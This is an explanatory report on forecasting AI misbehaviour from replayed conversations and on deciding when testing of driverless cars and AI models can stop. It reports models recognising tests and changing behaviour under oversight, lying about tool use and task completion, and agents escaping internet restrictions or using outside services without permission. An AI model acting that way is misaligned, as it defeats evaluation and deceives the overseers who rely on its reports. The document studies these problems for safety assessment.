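The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search repeated a month later may return different pages.

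Errors caused by an unfaithful environment are easier to correct than errors caused by users' future behaviour. A developer can also look for them before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and checking whether the replay reproduces the known failure rates. This check would miss a flaw that affects only the new model, for instance because the new model uses a tool in a way the current model never did.

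A long window of past conversations covers more seasons and uses, but a recent one is more like the conversations the new model will have. Williams and colleagues used long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the reverse was true of the behaviours that varied most.

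This evidence is indirect because it shows that rates drift, not that forecasts from recent weeks would have been more accurate. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the period. Still, the evidence shows why a large log can be misleading. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 came from about seven weeks, so their effective sample size for differences between weeks is small.

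### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. One task can involve hundreds of such actions. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could leak data or do damage.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and picked which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

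That result shows that one model could not tell the sessions apart, but a small inaccuracy in a simulated tool could escape notice and still change how often the agent misbehaves. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions provides more direct evidence, because it gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The sessions also came from the company's own staff, and outside customers may give agents quite different work.

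### Forecasts from old public conversations

Only the developer can replay private conversations, so outside researchers need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that were by then two to three years old (April 2023 to May 2024). They sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

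The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. The behaviours' real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even predictions this rough can separate the frequent failures from the rare ones. They are less useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last, since most rates change by much less than a factor of 11 between releases. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, predictions from WildChat conversations were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations.

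For the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large misses probably account for most of that difference. The likely cause is that WildChat consists mainly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, the old chats produced one of the six behaviours, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the right rate.

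Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The loss of accuracy was greater for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare the model's reasoning with what it told the user.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

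Replayed real conversations have another advantage over purpose-built tests because they look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
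|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The lowest figure for any purpose-built test set was 98.9%. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

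A test shows how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests but never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of test prompts. In a test of 10,000 prompts, it would treat only about 100 as ordinary requests, so there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A developer who saw none would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. A million prompts would produce about ten failures, for an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too low.

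Developers could in principle correct most of the earlier cases of distribution shift, such as new cameras or later malware, by collecting more suitable examples. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct because even a prompt on the right subject can contain signs that it is a test.

The figures of around 99% measure whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not how often it noticed one unprompted or changed its behaviour as a result. In its reasoning on the SWE-bench tasks, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. It did so 27% of the time in the tests for scheming, compared with 0.02% in real use. According to a separate monitor, reasoning about oversight often influenced the model's decisions in the scheming and cheating tests, but hardly ever in real use. The evidence of the problem is therefore strongest in the tests meant to reveal the most serious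 misbehaviour. These judgements rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss awareness it does not write down.

The close match between real and replayed conversations is good evidence that replaying removes the obvious clues. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and a more capable model might notice that it didn't write them.

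## How developers and regulators decide that testing can stop

Even with a forecast of a system's failures, someone must decide whether the system is good enough to release. Companies that test driverless cars make this decision often. In July 2026, *In the Driver's Seat* described how nine of them make it, based on interviews with one employee from each.

### What nine companies use

The interviewees worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, mostly for large manufacturers. One engineering manager decides whether a round of tests is finished by comparing the results with requirements set before it began. Two interviewees use measures of performance and coverage to judge whether they need more tests. Two rely partly on experience when the measurements are inconclusive, and two said that time and resources affect how much they test.

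Deciding when to stop testing the whole car is harder. Two interviewees look for what the study calls data saturation, meaning the company has collected enough driving data and the car has kept behaving as expected as the miles accumulated. One of them works with staggered releases, each with a mileage target. The other said it is difficult to know how much road data would show that a system is mature. A third interviewee treats official certification tests as a minimum and the record of human drivers as a higher standard.

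The study concludes that companies combine these criteria and that none is enough on its own. Interviewees knew of no generally effective way to define "safe enough". The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, and nobody checked the interviewees' accounts against company records, so the study can't show how common each criterion is. The finding that there is no agreed standard is more credible, because interviewees at very different companies reported it.

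The criteria also differ in how much evidence of safety they provide. Running out of money is a reason to stop testing but not evidence that a car is safe, and two interviewees said that limited resources can force teams to accept known limitations. Saturation provides evidence only about the conditions in which the cars have been driving. Waymo's crash rate stayed low even while its cars were entering closed freeway work zones.

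### Staged release as a decision rule

In a staged release, the developer deploys a system in steps, and the system's record in each step determines whether the next can begin. At each step, the developer only has to support a much smaller claim, about the next few weeks or months rather than the system's whole life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how large each step can be.

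They start with *P*, the assessor's initial confidence that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap, such as a serious accident. Suppose the fleet has completed *T* vehicle-months without one, and the developer wants to run it for *k* times as long again. If the car does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through the first *T* vehicle-months anyway. Its chance of also getting through the next *kT* is then *x*^*k*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no mishap in the next step is

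(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses the value that makes the result lowest. That value lies in the middle of the range, because a very dangerous car would probably have had a mishap already and a nearly perfect car probably won't have one soon.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 80% confident at the start and wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each step. With *P* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, the worst value of *x* is about 0.61, and the formula gives 0.90. Each vehicle-month without a mishap therefore supports three more. The company runs one car in the first month and three in the second, for a record of four vehicle-months. The rule would then allow 12 cars in the third month, but the company runs nine. Its record is now 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, enough to run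 the nine cars for 4.3 months.

A car for public roads is unlikely to be free of faults, so the 80% in this example is the confidence that it has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the 52 vehicle-months total 520,000 kilometres. Over that distance, an accident rate that low would add only about half a percentage point to the risk, so treating it as zero makes little difference for a small test fleet, but would make a large one for a fleet of thousands.

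The first month needs a separate justification. With no record, the formula guarantees only the initial 80%, so the risk of a mishap could be as high as 20%. A company could reduce the harm by putting a safety driver in the first car.

Later steps also depend heavily on the initial confidence. To have a 99% chance of no mishap with the same threefold steps, the assessor must start 98% confident. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates no evidence "out of thin air". Its advantage over the RAND calculation is that it requires less. A record of 13 vehicle-months is useless for showing that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do, but it can help to justify the next four months of a small trial.

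### How fast a fleet can grow

A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A fleet that has run for time *t* will have *k* + 1 times its present exposure when it has run for √(*k* + 1) × *t*, so the record supports a further period of

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*.

With *k* = 3, a year without a mishap supports one more year of growth, or three more years of operation if the fleet stays the same size.

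Exposure rises particularly sharply when mass production starts. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot in which five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. The assessor began 92% confident and wants a 95% chance of no mishap, which gives *k* = 5, so the 120 vehicle-months of operation support another 600. That is ten years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if the factory adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the period above 15 months. A regulator who approved the pilot for a number of years without limiting the number of vehicles could therefore permit far more exposure than the evidence supported.

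The rule works only while there are no mishaps. After one, the assessor knows that the car has a fault, and the method gives no basis for confidence in further operation. That is sensible after a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres. But even a car that meets its target will eventually have an accident if enough people use it, and Bishop and colleagues have no rule yet for deciding whether a car that has had an accident still meets its target.

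### What the record is worth in a new context

Like the zero-failure bound, the model is valid only if the system and the mix of journeys stay the same. Bishop and colleagues note that one test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. They would accept a change to the car only if the developer can show that the change has not made the car less safe. Adding cars in the same city therefore fits the rule much better than adding a city, freeways or new software.

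*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of an old operating record can count after the context changes. In its example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and is about to continue into spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous, and 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season. The assessor has to support a weaker claim, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the new season.

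An assessor who ignores the winter record has 84% confidence in the claim after 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Counting 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that to 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 more in summer would. Further winter driving would add less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

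The 90% confidence in the example is a judgement based on adverse conditions making up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. The lower share is a good reason to expect fewer failures in summer, but it would mislead an assessor if there were a summer danger missing from the list, such as many more children playing near the road. If the system were moving from summer to winter instead, the assessor would have no such reason to expect an improvement, and the summer record would count for less.

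Even within one context, a long record without failures can justify less confidence than it seems to. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an assessor who suspects that test results may be correlated. In its worst-case analysis, the assessor's confidence rises with failure-free tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This extreme result comes from a pessimistic method, but it gives a company good reason to show that each stage included varied and difficult conditions as well as enough miles.

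### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and aerospace, railway and car engineers also use it. The case starts with a general claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe on Phoenix freeways", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

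Test results are only part of the evidence in a safety case. A developer who relies on a simulator also has to explain why its results apply to real roads. If the tests covered 2,000 combinations of conditions, the developer has to justify leaving out the others. These explanations make gaps easier to see. For example, a safety case for freeway driving would need a claim that the car recognises closed work zones, and a low crash rate on city streets would not support that claim.

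The argument itself can be wrong, and doubt about it may matter more than the risk it calculates. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. The assessor is 90% sure that the analysis is sound, and thinks the chance could be 1 in 100 if it isn't. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Refining the main calculation from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million would make no noticeable difference.

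Strigini's remedy is a backup claim that could hold even if the main one fails. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 9% chance that the main analysis is wrong but a separate argument still limits the risk to 1 in 10,000, and a 1% chance that both are wrong. The overall risk falls to about 1 in 9,000. Safe operation also gradually makes the worst possibilities less likely. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

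### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that many of these proposals use the term "safety case" but omit much of the established method. A conventional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly concern the moment of release, and their argument is that a finished model is safe because its developer has found no serious problem.

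Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine by firing birds into it, but they trust it largely because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. The equivalent for a language model might include changing its training to limit how much it can help someone make biological weapons. They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A case written this way can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

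The criticism of release-day arguments is convincing, since a test with no failures leaves much uncertain. The proposed remedy is harder to apply to AI than to engines, because nobody can calculate how a change in training data will alter the rate of deception, while an engine designer can often calculate how a thicker blade will change the risk of a fracture. Records of careful development would still help an assessor, but would support a weaker conclusion than similar records do for an engine.

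OpenAI took up the idea on 29 September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and one got past its internet restrictions during training in September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. They cover alignment (getting the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, for instance, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which training must stop.

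The guidelines do not require a full safety case for training, and they do not cover release. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that unpredictable new behaviour at each level of capability makes them difficult to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among its new processes and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public.

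In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi reports that the September guidelines also call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He welcomes these measures but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This is a good suggestion because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and so give earlier warning.

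OpenAI has applied a form of staging to training. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company's largest planned training run would wait while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A fleet's clean record supports adding identical cars, but a larger training run produces a different model. To justify the larger run from good behaviour in smaller ones, the developer also needs evidence that behaviour changes predictably with scale.

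### The cost of waiting

While testing continues, people may suffer harm that the system would have prevented. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, makes this argument for driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the earlier release saved more lives under every set of assumptions they tried, in some cases by more than half a million. The early cars would prevent some deaths, and experience on the road would help developers improve later cars.

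A regulator would struggle to apply the 10% rule, because nobody can measure so small an improvement before release. Showing a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles, by the same method that gave 11 billion for a 20% improvement. The regulator would in practice be approving a car that someone believes is 10% safer than a human driver but that might be more dangerous.

The benefit also depends on the cars continuing to improve. Bishop and colleagues caution that with machine learning, repairs after accidents may not steadily reduce the failure rate, which could instead move up and down. They also mention a manufacturer's fear that any accident early in a new model's life could turn the public against it. If a few early deaths delayed adoption by a decade, an early release could lead to more deaths overall. Even if fewer people died overall, the risk might still be unfair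 to pedestrians or road workers, who never chose to take part.

Staged release limits the harm from a mistake. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 330 extra deaths a year at the 2013 death rate. At a hundredth of the driving, they would cause about 33. If the cars were instead 10% safer, they would save the same numbers of lives, so a small first stage also gives up most of the early benefit. Kalra and Groves's argument therefore best supports starting small-scale use early and expanding quickly if the record is good, and gives little reason to skip the stages.

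Much of the loss from delaying a language model's deployment can fall on its developer. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep cautious developers from falling behind rivals. It proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each new level of capability. A shared rule would reduce the pressure to stop testing early, but only if developers agreed on what counts as demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

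### What the rules ask for

A regulator can set a tolerable failure rate, require a process, or do both. Aviation has its billion-hour target, but for software faults Western regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of a statistical demonstration. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because each system is usually one of several layers of protection and so has a less extreme target.

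Newer rules for learned systems mostly require a process.

| Rule | Status | What the developer has to provide | Number for "enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | An audit of its safety processes, track and road tests, and reports from use | For some manoeuvres, but not for test miles or the overall crash rate |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices | Final since December 2024, not legally binding | A description of the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks | None; the developer proposes criteria and the FDA reviews them |
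| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Adopted in 2024; these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Tests against thresholds set in advance, stated accuracy and monitoring after sale | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" |

The UN regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard for avoiding collisions. Testers can check a system against this standard in a particular situation, such as another car cutting in, but the standard doesn't settle how many situations are enough. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies heavily on safety cases.

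The FDA lets a developer agree in advance on which changes it will make to its software and what tests each new version must pass. If a version passes, the developer can release it without submitting a new application. Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents the developer from lowering them after a disappointing result. But the plan needs a supply of new test data, so that the developer does not reuse one test set for every update.

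The EU's requirement to set thresholds before testing has the same advantage, though the Act leaves developers to justify the thresholds. The Act's monitoring requirement resembles the recurring local validation that some researchers want hospitals to carry out, but the main duty falls on the system's supplier. A supplier can pool data from many users but may miss a problem at one small site.

Companies' own rules for frontier models are just as open-ended. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model with a High level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", a standard with no numerical threshold. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relates the company's practices to California's law on frontier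 AI and to the separate EU duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI called in September 2026 for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can recognize that a system should not be released even without an agreed threshold. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had launched less than a month earlier. thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new model had got worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when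 that might be unsafe.

OpenAI could make this decision without knowing the exact rate of either behaviour or defining an acceptable one. The new model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, and users could keep using the older model, so waiting had fairly little downside. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

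Developers can stop testing and reject a model on far less data than they need to release it. Suppose a model must misbehave in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and a developer tests it on 1,000. If it misbehaves three times, the developer can be almost certain that it breaks the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would misbehave three or more times in only about 1 in 6,500 such tests. If it never misbehaves, the developer learns much less, because a model that misbehaves ten times as often as the limit allows would still have a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 tasks without misbehaving.

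Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on passed tests than on failed ones, because a model's recognition that it is being tested can hide failures but is unlikely to cause them. Failures can still mislead if the test is faulty, as many tasks in SWE-bench Verified were, so a developer should check what happened before abandoning a system. That usually means examining a few known cases, which is far easier than searching for undiscovered failures.

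Passing a test is weaker evidence when developers have adjusted the model to pass it after an earlier failure. OpenAI hopes to train the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it in future versions of GPT-6. If the company adjusts the model until it passes the tests that Astra failed, the model may have become more honest, or it may only have adapted to those tests. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need new tests that it hadn't used while adjusting the model.
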